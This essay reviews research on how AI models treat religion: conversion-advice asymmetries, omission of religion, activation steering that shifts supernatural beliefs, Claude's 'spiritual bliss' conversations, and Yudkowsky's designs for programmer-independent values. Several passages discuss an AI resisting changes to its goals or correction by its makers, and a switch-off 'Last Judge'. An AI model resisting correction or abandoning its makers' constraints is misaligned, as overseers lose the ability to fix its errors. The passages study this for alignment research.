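Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, asked 20 models for advice about changing religion. In one message, a simulated user wrote that he had been a Hindu all his life and now felt drawn towards becoming a Buddhist, and asked for the model's thoughts. Another message reversed the two religions. The researchers used 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gave 182 ordered pairs (14 × 13) and 3,640 answers across the 20 models. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging the change) to 7 (strongly encouraging it). As a check, six people rated 28 answers, and GPT-5.4's rating was within a point of their consensus 88% of the time.

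A model could reasonably encourage everyone who wants to convert, or urge everyone to be careful. In either case, its average rating should be about the same for people joining a religion as for people leaving it. If the averages are 5 for joining and 3 for leaving, the model favours that religion by two points. The researchers measured a model's asymmetry by averaging the size of this gap over all 14 groups.

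All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds of a model encouraging someone to join were 67% lower for the Jehovah's Witnesses than for the Catholic Church, and the odds of it encouraging someone to leave were 58% higher. On average, the models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh religions and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism.

The models tended to treat atheism as something people can easily take up or give up, which is different from arguing against it. Their odds of encouraging someone to become an atheist were only 17% lower than for becoming a Catholic, but their odds of encouraging someone to leave their current position were 103% higher for an atheist than for a Catholic.

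Israelsen and colleagues decline to call these asymmetries bias. Some religions do not accept new members, and some demand much more of their members than others. When a Protestant asked about becoming a Jehovah's Witness, GPT-5.4 warned that the group shuns some former members and leaves little room for dissent. A friend who knew this might give the same warning, but would have less reason to warn a Jehovah's Witness who asked about becoming a Protestant. Yet the researchers conclude that it is "abundantly clear" that the models' present behaviour is unsatisfactory. If an asymmetry can be good advice, the existence of asymmetries is not enough to show that the behaviour is unsatisfactory.

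Differences between models are harder to explain by facts about the religions, because those facts are the same whichever model gives the advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. Grok 4.20 had the largest asymmetry, and it favoured atheism and agnosticism, which several other models disfavoured. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of any kind, while the other companies' models tended to encourage them.

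The religions involved accounted for 30% of the variation in the ratings. Differences in how encouraging the models were overall accounted for 15%, and differences in how particular models treated particular religions accounted for 21%. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training causes much of the disagreement between models. That is plausible, since the companies probably use much of the same text in pretraining. But the researchers did not compare models before and after post-training, which Bladon and Bent did for disputes between countries, so differences in the pretraining text could also contribute.

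The ratings have weaknesses too. GPT-5.4 rated its own answers as well as the other models', and its instructions described the task as looking for bias. Its ratings of Gemini's answers, which often suggested combining two faiths, differed from the human raters' by 0.8 points on average. Rewording the user's question did not change the overall pattern, though the researchers tried this with only three models and four of the groups.

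The study measures how models treat people's religious choices. This matters to the people making those choices, but even perfect ratings would not show which religion a model treats as true. A model can encourage someone to become a Catholic without representing Catholic doctrine as correct, just as a careers adviser can encourage someone to become a nurse without thinking that nursing is the best job.

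### When models leave religion out

Several of the same researchers also studied how often models mention religion when the user has not. Most of them work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Their backgrounds may have influenced which questions they chose to ask, but other researchers can ask the models the same questions and check the answers.

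*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) introduces AllFaith, a test of 150 questions such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" Most of the questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers and their partners at other universities added others. They put every question to 27 models, again with an empty system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer 1 if it referred to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader, and 0 otherwise. A single mention of prayer was enough to score 1. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

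The researchers also surveyed 1,125 Americans. Each rated ten questions from a pool of 343 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The averages were around 3 ("maybe"). Religious people expected such references more often, but non-religious people also gave moderate ratings.

The gap between people and models is partly a result of how the researchers built the test. They chose the 150 questions from the pool of 343 because those showed the greatest mismatch between what people expected and what models did. Across the whole pool, which gives a fairer comparison, models were only slightly more likely to mention religion on the questions where people most expected it (a correlation of 0.257).

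Survey respondents also had to imagine a conversation between "two ordinary people", not one with an AI system. Someone might expect a friend to suggest prayer but find the same suggestion intrusive from a company's software. So their answers don't show how often people want a chatbot to bring up religion.

Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion more readily when answering abstract questions, such as those about death or truth, than when someone needs help with grief, marriage or addiction. If so, models tend to leave religion out where many believers rely on it most. But the evidence about grief is unclear, because the paper lists grief in one passage among the subjects on which models mentioned religion more often, and in a later passage among those on which they mentioned religion least.

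In one of the paper's examples, a user who feels he has made many mistakes in the past year asks what he should do. GPT-5.4 tells him to sort the mistakes into groups, apologise where he hurt people and write himself a short rulebook. The researchers object that the answer leaves out confession, repentance and forgiveness, which religions offer for this situation. They count the answer as having no religious content, although it suggests that a "spiritual advisor" might help in serious cases. Their criticism still has some force, since a believer may want to be forgiven as well as to do better next year.

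Another example is less convincing. When asked its age, GPT-5.4 said the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and the researchers object that it did not mention creation narratives. A user who wants to know what Genesis teaches can ask that. Adding young-earth creationism to an answer about the measured age of the universe might suggest that the measurements are in doubt. Designers therefore have to decide which questions religion helps to answer, and a devout team and a team of atheists would probably disagree about many of them.

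The companies may not have decided this deliberately. Wingate and colleagues found almost nothing about religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. They suspect models leave religion out because training favours therapeutic and practical advice. Anthropic did consult some religious people about the constitution. Willison noticed that the document's acknowledgements include two Catholic clergymen, Father Brendan McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe. Two Catholics cannot represent other faiths, and the acknowledgements do not show what either man recommended or whether Anthropic changed anything as a result.

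### A side effect of safety training

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests. They often also train them to deny being conscious, because a chatbot that claims to have feelings can mislead vulnerable users. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) investigated what else this training changes in three small open models: Meta's Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

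The researchers altered the models' internal activity while the models answered survey questions, without retraining them. One alteration offset the effect of safety training, and the other strengthened the models' representation of themselves as conscious. The table shows the three models' average answers.

| Question | Unaltered | Safety training offset | Self-consciousness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
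| Belief in God (1 to 6) | 4.58 | 4.81 | 5.01 |
| Belief in ghosts, telepathy and similar things (0 to 3) | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 |
| Probability of answering yes to life after death | 14% | 47% | 77% |

The percentages are converted from the researchers' scale, which runs from −1 (no) to +1 (yes). By the same conversion, about 81% of people answer yes. The unaltered models were much more doubtful about an afterlife than most people, and strengthening their representation of themselves as conscious removed nearly all the difference.

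If safety training caused the doubt, then a training choice made for one purpose changed the models' answers about something else. The requests that the researchers used to identify the effect of safety training were nearly all about malicious acts, and hardly any treated a machine as if it were human. Safety training could have produced a model that doubts the afterlife without anyone at Meta or Google wanting one or even considering the matter. In that case, the models' answers would be novel but would still depend on what the designers did. The devout team might give its machine ordinary safety training and find it less inclined than they were to believe in heaven. We could not predict this from the team's beliefs alone.

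Kim and colleagues offer an explanation based on human psychology. People who readily see minds in animals and objects are also more likely to believe in gods and spirits. A model that has learned to deny having a mind may become less willing to attribute minds to anything except people. Consistent with this, offsetting safety training raised the models' average rating of animals' minds from 4.04 to 5.59 out of 10 but did not significantly change their rating of human minds.

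The evidence about God in particular is thin. The smallest model's average answer was 5.00 in all three conditions. Llama's average rose from 4.13 to 4.66 when the researchers offset its safety training, but only to 4.41 when they strengthened its representation of itself as conscious. Only the larger Gemma followed the pattern in the table, with averages of 4.55, 4.82 and then 5.48. The paper's supplement also gives slightly different overall averages from the main text, and describes the question as having four possible answers where the main text has six.

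The other two rows show larger changes, but these may have little to do with religion. Of the 13 supernatural items, vampires, witches and werewolves rose most when the researchers strengthened self-consciousness. People who come to believe in God do not usually start believing in werewolves too, so the altered models may have become more willing to say that all sorts of things exist. They did not raise every rating, though, because their ratings of human minds stayed at about 7 out of 10.

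A survey answer is also different from a settled belief. The researchers who planted false claims about cake baking in their models checked whether the models used those claims in practical tasks and kept them when challenged. Kim and colleagues did not test belief in God or an afterlife this way. A model that chooses "yes" from a list might abandon that answer when asked for a reason.

Offsetting safety training in a finished model also differs from never giving the model that training. A fairer test would compare two models whose training differed only in whether it included safety examples. Kim and colleagues refer in their title to restoring human beliefs, but they did not ask the models the survey questions before post-training, so they have not shown that the models gave more human answers to begin with. They acknowledge that they have not established whether a model's view of its own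 consciousness connects safety training to its religious answers. All three models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the ones most people use now, which may behave differently.

### When copies of Claude talk to each other

Anthropic found another spiritual tendency that it had not planned. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025), the company's report on its pre-release tests of the two models, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns each between copies of Claude Opus 4. The copies were free to talk about anything, and they nearly always turned to consciousness and their own existence. By the end, most were exchanging thanks and writing about cosmic unity, sometimes in Sanskrit or emojis, and some sent messages that were almost empty.

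The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one, about 54 times on average. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to drift towards from many starting points. In some tests that gave a model a particular task or role, including harmful ones, about 13% of conversations also reached this state within 50 turns.

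The copies of Claude almost never mentioned supernatural beings, and their themes were closer to Buddhism and other Eastern traditions, so they were not converting to theism. If Claude had been reporting a conclusion about religion, many Christians, Muslims and atheists would reject it.

The writer Scott Alexander suggested in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) that a slight leaning towards spiritual language can build up when two copies of Claude talk, because each responds to what the other has just written. Similarly, when people repeatedly ask an image generator to reproduce its own last picture, a bias too slight to notice in one picture can turn the series into a caricature. If every turn made spiritual language 10% more common, it would be about 17 times as common after 30 turns. A human user would normally change the subject or ask for help with something long before that.

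This explains how a small tendency could grow, but not where it came from. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude to behave like this. It did train Claude to be warm, curious and open-minded, and two speakers with those qualities and no task might well end up talking about the nature of existence. Pretraining text also contains many stories in which a machine becomes conscious. Kim and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, since the copies usually discussed their own consciousness before turning to spiritual themes. But nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in Claude, a much larger model with different training.

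Because the speakers were copies of one model, their agreement is not evidence that they had discovered something. A more informative test would pair Claude with another company's model, or with a version of Claude given different post-training, and check whether the conversation still took the same turn.

Anthropic also observed the pattern in other Claude models of the time. It has since released several more generations and changed how it trains them, so the 2025 figures do not show how often today's models would do the same.

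## Can an AI be built so that it does not matter who built it?

If another company had trained Claude, the copies might never have drifted towards spiritual talk. Yudkowsky was looking for a way to avoid this kind of dependence long before there were language models to test. In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a message to the mailing list SL4, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that the design study he had published a year earlier was meant to answer the question "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?" People often assumed that he was trying to stop AIs from turning on us. Specifically, he wanted a strategy that would lead to the same, best possible AI whoever followed it.

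He gave two reasons. The first was that a self-improving AI, or the effects of a choice it makes, might last forever, and if small flaws in its programmers could spoil the result, no programmers would be good enough. The second was that the programmers would be acting on behalf of everyone, and he thought that giving their own moral outlook a privileged place in the AI would be stealing from humanity.

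He called the resulting principle the Law of Programmer Symmetry. Under it, programmers should adopt a strategy only if they would be comfortable with a different team using it. The strategy should also lead that team's AI to an equally good morality, whatever the team believed at the start. The devout team cannot adopt the strategy "teach the machine whatever we are sure of", because it would not want the atheists to do the same.

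### Treating the programmers' word as evidence

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* was the first detailed attempt at such a strategy. It had to address the problem of Omohundro's book-loving machine, because an AI that is certain of its goals will resist any change to them, even if its programmers added one of them by mistake.

In Yudkowsky's remedy, external reference semantics, the AI treats its goal, which he called Friendliness, as something outside itself that it knows only imperfectly. The AI's description of Friendliness is a hypothesis, and the programmers' statements are evidence about what Friendliness is.

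In his example, the AI is 90% sure an action is friendly. It believes programmers object to 90% of unfriendly actions, but to only one friendly action in 10,000. A programmer then calls the action unfriendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, there are 9,000 in which the action is unfriendly and the programmer objects, and nine in which it is friendly and the programmer objects. The AI's probability that the action is unfriendly therefore rises from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or about 99.9%.

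The AI treats the programmer's statement as almost conclusive, but only because it thinks programmers are reliable. If it learned that they objected to friendly and unfriendly actions equally often, the same statement would not change its opinion.

The AI also has a reason to let its programmers keep correcting it, since their corrections could improve its description of Friendliness. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting that description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, Yudkowsky puts the plan's chance of being friendly at 81%.

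Yudkowsky compared this with two simpler designs. An AI that pursued "whatever my concept of Friendliness contains" could replace the contents with something easy to achieve and count that as success. An AI that pursued a fixed description would not have this problem, but it would also resist improvements to the description.

A deliberate lie might destroy a young AI's trust in its programmers, even if honest mistakes did not, because people who lie about one thing may also lie about how to detect lies. Suppose the devout team forged a report of a miracle to strengthen its machine's faith. If the machine found out, it might have to doubt everything the team had taught it, including its methods of reasoning. Yudkowsky called this a philosophical crisis and warned programmers never to overstate their confidence, even for a good cause.

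### Learning why people hold their moral views

An AI that learned only its programmers' verdicts would have trouble with questions they had never considered. Yudkowsky therefore wanted it to learn the causes of those verdicts, which he called shapers. They include principles such as moral equality, emotions such as sympathy, and habits of thought such as expecting a reason for any exception.

For example, suppose someone proposes that an AI should give half as much weight to the wishes of people whose surnames end in "p". Nobody taught us a rule about surnames, but most of us would reject this immediately because we see no reason to treat these people differently. An AI that had learned to look for reasons could reject it too.

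Knowing the shapers also lets the AI correct its programmers. Suppose a programmer says a town should drive out a family because he wants to protect the town's children and believes the family poisoned the well. If the AI discovers that the well is clean, it can keep his concern for the children, drop the false belief and conclude that the family should stay.

Programmers sometimes feel that something is wrong without knowing why. The AI should treat such a feeling, which Yudkowsky called an anchor, as a sign that there may be a good reason nobody has stated. If the programmers' stated argument turns out to be bad, the AI looks for a better one before dropping the conclusion.

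Yudkowsky expected this to bring different teams' machines closer together. When people justify a moral view, and then justify that justification, they tend to appeal to things that more and more listeners accept. So if two people each taught such an AI, the AIs' philosophies would probably be much closer to each other than the two people's philosophies were. If both people also wanted an AI that did not depend on its programmers, he thought the two AIs would quite probably be identical. He thought a mature AI would give its programmers' morality no more weight than anyone else's, and could find and remove a preconception hidden in its own source code.

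In the 2002 message, Yudkowsky compared people's moral judgements, which differ, to molecules, and emotions such as sympathy, which nearly everyone shares, to atoms. The AI would work back from the judgements to the emotions. But people feel sympathy with different strengths, so the AI would have to choose one, perhaps the average or the maximum. He suggested that it try the maximum and see whether the programmers recognised the result as a more altruistic philosophy, so at that stage their own judgement would still decide.

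Religion shows the limits of the method more clearly. Suppose a devout programmer says that nobody should work on Sundays, because he is grateful to God and believes that God commanded a day of rest. The machine can share the gratitude, but it has to decide whether the belief is a factual error like the one about the well. If the devout team's machine has learned its builders' view of what counts as evidence for God, it will keep the rule, while the atheists' machine will drop it. Shapers can turn some moral disagreements into factual ones. This is useful when both sides agree how to check the facts, but these two teams disagree about what counts as evidence for God.

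Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be able to question shapers, and even its own design, by tracing where they came from. It would follow the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. For example, a stray "q" in the word "friendly" has no validity, because it came from a slip of the finger. But if the AI traces its values back through its programmers and human evolution to the Big Bang, it reaches causes with no validity, and the rule seems to invalidate everything. Yudkowsky answered that the rule would also invalidate itself, though he admitted to being "slightly shaky on this part". A theist could say that the chain ends in God, who needs no further source of validity, so where the questioning stops may depend on one's religion.

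### What humanity would want if it knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a different target, the extrapolated volition of humanity as a whole. In his first example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, so someone who knows where the diamond is would not help him much by handing him box A.

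Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would choose if they were improved in certain ways. Yudkowsky asks what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". He includes the last condition because people's values develop partly through talking to one another.

Fred also wants to kill a man named Steve. He says this is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he realises that celestial beings are a myth. It concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

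In this example, Fred loses a religious belief but keeps the moral aspiration that went with it. Yudkowsky stipulates that the belief is a myth, just as he stipulates where the diamond is. Neighbours who still believed in celestial beings would say that Fred had lost a true belief.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, which is more complicated than a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. If the predictions became too uncertain, the AI should stop and call a programmer. Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated volition could replace or shut down.

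He thought this would allow for religion without any special rule. If some scripture really is the source of all goodness, people who knew more would presumably want to follow it. If the AI predicted that people would not want to be predicted by a machine without an immortal soul, it should fail early and do no harm.

### Programmers with other convictions

To test the proposal, Yudkowsky imagined members of al-Qaeda who were brilliant enough to build such an AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building one. Another suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and implement it, but a third points out that he would never take that advice. They need advice that he could accept and that would still correct his deepest errors, and they should follow it themselves because they may have deep errors too.

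Yudkowsky thought they would advise him to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more. They would also fear that his errors had marked him too deeply, so they would tell him to include everyone in the world, because they could not persuade him to include only Muslims. He considered this advice the same as his own proposal. One of his aims was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting design, though he admitted that he did not know whether several equally careful teams would have nothing to fight over.

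The story shows why a fair-minded team might choose the proposal, but it assumes that each team doubts itself. A team certain of its revelation might agree that atheists should doubt themselves but see no reason to doubt itself. If someone cited the Law of Programmer Symmetry and pointed out that its rivals feel just as certain, the team might reply that its rivals are wrong.

Treating everyone alike could also leave minorities unprotected. A reader worried that 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible but refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design, because the programmers would then be imposing their own views. If he listed ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. The design would therefore not guarantee a small sect the freedom to practise its religion. The only safeguard he offered was that someone acting as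 a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and be able to switch the AI off.

### The religious objection

Most people are religious, and many AI designers are not. For a devout Christian or Muslim, reaching heaven may matter more than anything an AI could provide in this life. A Buddhist may hope to escape craving altogether. An AI can learn what people like by watching how they respond to what they get, but it gets no such feedback once they die.

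A designer who takes these values seriously faces a dilemma. If the AI serves people's present values, it may have to pursue goals it considers impossible. If it serves the values they would have after learning more, believers may see it as a tool for converting them.

The opposite danger is that an AI might lock people into a mistaken faith because they seem to value faith. A woman might ask her AI to protect her from doubt, and it might then remove unsettling books from her reading list and steer her away from friends who have left the church. If her religion is false, she may never find out. An atheist who told an AI to keep religious arguments away from him would run the same risk.

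Perhaps the AI could help people reason better and leave the conclusions to them. This seems less intrusive, but the designers would need to know what good reasoning is. A believer may think it includes trust in tradition or revelation, while an atheist may think it largely means learning to do without them.

Bostrom offers a partial answer in *Superintelligence*. The Afghan Taliban and a group of Swedish humanists disagree about almost everything, but both could support the use of humanity's extrapolated volition, because each presumably thinks that people who knew more would come to agree with them.

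This gives both sides a reason not to fight. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a conflict over the design, and the conflict would destroy a fifth of what the winner hoped to gain. If complete success is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Either side should then prefer the extrapolation if it thinks the extrapolation has more than a 40% chance of vindicating it. But a side that was sure of building the AI first, without a fight, could expect a value of 1 from building in its own creed, and would hold back only out of fairness or doubt about that creed.

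The two sides cannot both be right, and their agreement might break down if they found out who was wrong. Yudkowsky recognized this when he wrote that if the al-Qaeda programmers appointed a Last Judge, he would not want them to discover "that we'll all end up as atheists". He would rather they kept imagining the triumph of Islam and were not tempted to interfere.

Some believers would not expect a procedure that consults only human wishes to vindicate them. A Christian who thinks human nature is fallen has little reason to assume that people would choose what God wants, however much they knew and however long they thought. She would therefore not regard the procedure as neutral.

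### Who decides what counts as knowing more?

Everyone agrees that opening both of Fred's boxes would show who is right about where the diamond is. Nobody can settle the existence of God this way, yet the AI must give the people it extrapolates some belief about it. According to Yudkowsky, the AI would use whatever other knowledge it had, such as the location of the diamond.

Any influence the designers have on the AI's beliefs would therefore affect what it concludes everyone wants. Suppose both teams build such an AI and apply it to a Hindu farmer. Each AI works out what he would want if he were better informed. The devout team's AI assumes he would learn that its makers' God exists, while the atheists' AI assumes he would learn that there are no gods. Each reports its result as the farmer's own volition, and the two may give opposite answers even though they followed the same procedure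 with the same farmer.

A machine that was unsure whether God exists could work out what the farmer would want if he knew that God existed and what he would want if he knew that God did not, then act only on the wishes common to both. That would reduce the damage, but the designers would still influence how sure the machine was.

Yudkowsky conceded that someone has to choose where the process starts. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote. He also explained that designers cannot avoid this choice by consulting the wisest people, because they need a definition of wisdom to find those people. They can only start with a rough definition, ask what definition people would choose if they were wiser in that sense, and repeat with the new definition.

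Whether the starting point matters in the end depends on how the revisions go. For example, the definition might include a weight between 0 and 1 for religious testimony, which the devout team sets at 0.9 and the atheists set at 0.1. If the extrapolated people move the weight halfway towards 0.5 in each round, the difference between the teams' weights shrinks from 0.8 to 0.025 in five rounds. But people who trust testimony may hear more testimony in favour of trusting it, while people who distrust it may find more reasons for distrust. The two weights would then move towards 1 and 0, and each group would endorse its own result.

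Yudkowsky accepted that different starting points might lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own standard. His comment was "okay. Whatever", as long as the result was a nice place to live. That attitude is reasonable when the results are two good ways of running a city, but it is harder to accept when they disagree about whether God exists, particularly for someone who thinks people's salvation depends on the answer.

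He also suggested that the AI might survey many possible starting points to see where they lead. Designers could turn this into a test by running the process once from each team's definition and acting only on conclusions that both runs reach. Those conclusions would be programmer-independent, at least with respect to the two teams. They would probably include "do not exterminate humanity", but might well include nothing about God.

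Yudkowsky had doubts about the proposal from the start. He wrote in the essay that it had become obsolete within two days and that he might scrap the idea in 2005. He also wrote that his younger self, who had first looked for ways to refer moral questions back to humanity, had not got the theory right on his first try, "not even close". In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) judged that giving an AI this goal was unworkable on a first attempt because what the AI would have to learn was far too complex, though he had not concluded that the goal was a bad one.

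### Asking the public

AI companies have tried the much simpler approach of asking people what principles a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 proposed rules for an AI system and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers kept the proposals that had broad support, merged similar ones and rewrote them for use in training.

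About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics and expressed similar political views, but the model trained on the public's version showed less bias towards social groups.

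Polling satisfies the Law of Programmer Symmetry better than writing the rules in-house. If the devout team and the atheists each polled a random sample of 1,000 people with the same questions, most of their results would be within three or four percentage points of each other. This part of the design would then depend much less on the teams' own beliefs than on those of the people they polled. A poll in Cairo would presumably produce different principles from one in Stockholm.

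The organisers still choose whom to ask, how to phrase the training principles and how much agreement to require for each statement. Requiring broad support tends to exclude anything that divides people, so a constitution made this way will probably contain little about God. That protects minorities from the majority's creed, but it may also encourage the silence about religion that Wingate and colleagues criticise.

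In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It found that they mostly agreed with its Model Spec. OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on and changed some passages in response.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to do more than count opinions. They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about the values behind their answer. Participants then judged, for pairs of values, whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. About 89% thought the resulting map of values was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest.

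This is a small, practical version of Yudkowsky's question about what we would want if we were wiser, but living people make the judgement instead of a machine predicting it. The participants decide what counts as wiser, though the researchers chose the questions and the interviewer. But whether a participant judges one value wiser than another may depend on whether she believes in God, and the AI cannot learn from a vote or a map of values whether she is right.

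### Leaving the AI free to question its values

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) discuss what designers owe to the AI itself if it deserves as much moral consideration as a human being. Designers might want to give such an AI a cheerful desire to sacrifice itself for them, as with a conscious space probe that longs to dive into the sun and send back data. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that this would be wrong even though the probe would get what it wanted, and that designers should give such an AI self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those that suit its makers.

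On this view, a devout team building this kind of AI could teach it to pray, but should also leave it able to question whether prayer was worthwhile and to stop. The atheists would likewise have to leave their AI able to take up prayer. This gives each AI a better chance of endorsing its values after really examining them. The two might still disagree, because each would start with the habits of thought its makers gave it.

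This kind of freedom also carries a risk for everyone else, because an AI that can abandon its makers' religion can perhaps also abandon their concern for human life. Anthropic's constitution takes a middle position, letting Claude disagree with the company but not resist correction. If a system deserved human-level consideration, Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument would count against that compromise, since we would not think a person free to question her values if her employer could rewrite them whenever it disagreed with her conclusions. A designer could reply that nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI has corrected its makers' mistakes or made a worse one of its own.
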